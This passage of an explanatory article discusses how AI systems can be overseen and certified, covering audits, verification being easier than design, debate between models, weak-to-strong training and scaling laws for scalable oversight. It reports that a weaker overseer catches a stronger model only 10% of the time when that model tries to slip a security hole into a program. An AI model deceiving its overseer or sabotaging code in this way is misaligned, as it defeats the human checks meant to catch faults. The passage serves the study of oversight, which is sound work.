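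No AI company has yet tried the audits, and the grading standards are untested. The audits could also be useful to certifiers. Athni warns that FDA reviewers who rely on AI to summarise evidence may gradually lose the ability to spot errors themselves. The agency could check for this by occasionally asking a reviewer to defend a decision without using Elsa, its AI tool.

### When checking is easier than designing

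Optimists about AI oversight point out that checking a solution can take much less skill than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. Given 83 and 97, they could check the answer in a minute, whether it came from a mathematician, a computer or a guess.

An AI tool that reports a fault in a program can often supply an input that makes the program fail. An engineer can then run the program on that input to confirm the fault without trusting the tool. But if the tool reports no faults, there is usually no similar way to check its result. A certifier can therefore use an unreliable AI tool more safely to reject a design than to approve one.

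Debate is meant to make approval easier to check. One AI model argues that an answer is right, another argues that it is wrong, and a less capable judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote from them. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

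A weaker model can also help to train a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 then performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was much better than the weaker model but still below GPT-4's full ability.

Results are worse when the stronger system is trying to deceive its overseer. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker model would succeed against one rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale. The overseer won 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% in a game where the stronger model tried to slip a security hole into a program. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

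Debate also depends on at least one model finding the fault. If an AI-designed aircraft part has a weakness that both models miss, it will not come up in the debate, and even an excellent judge will have no reason to reject the part.
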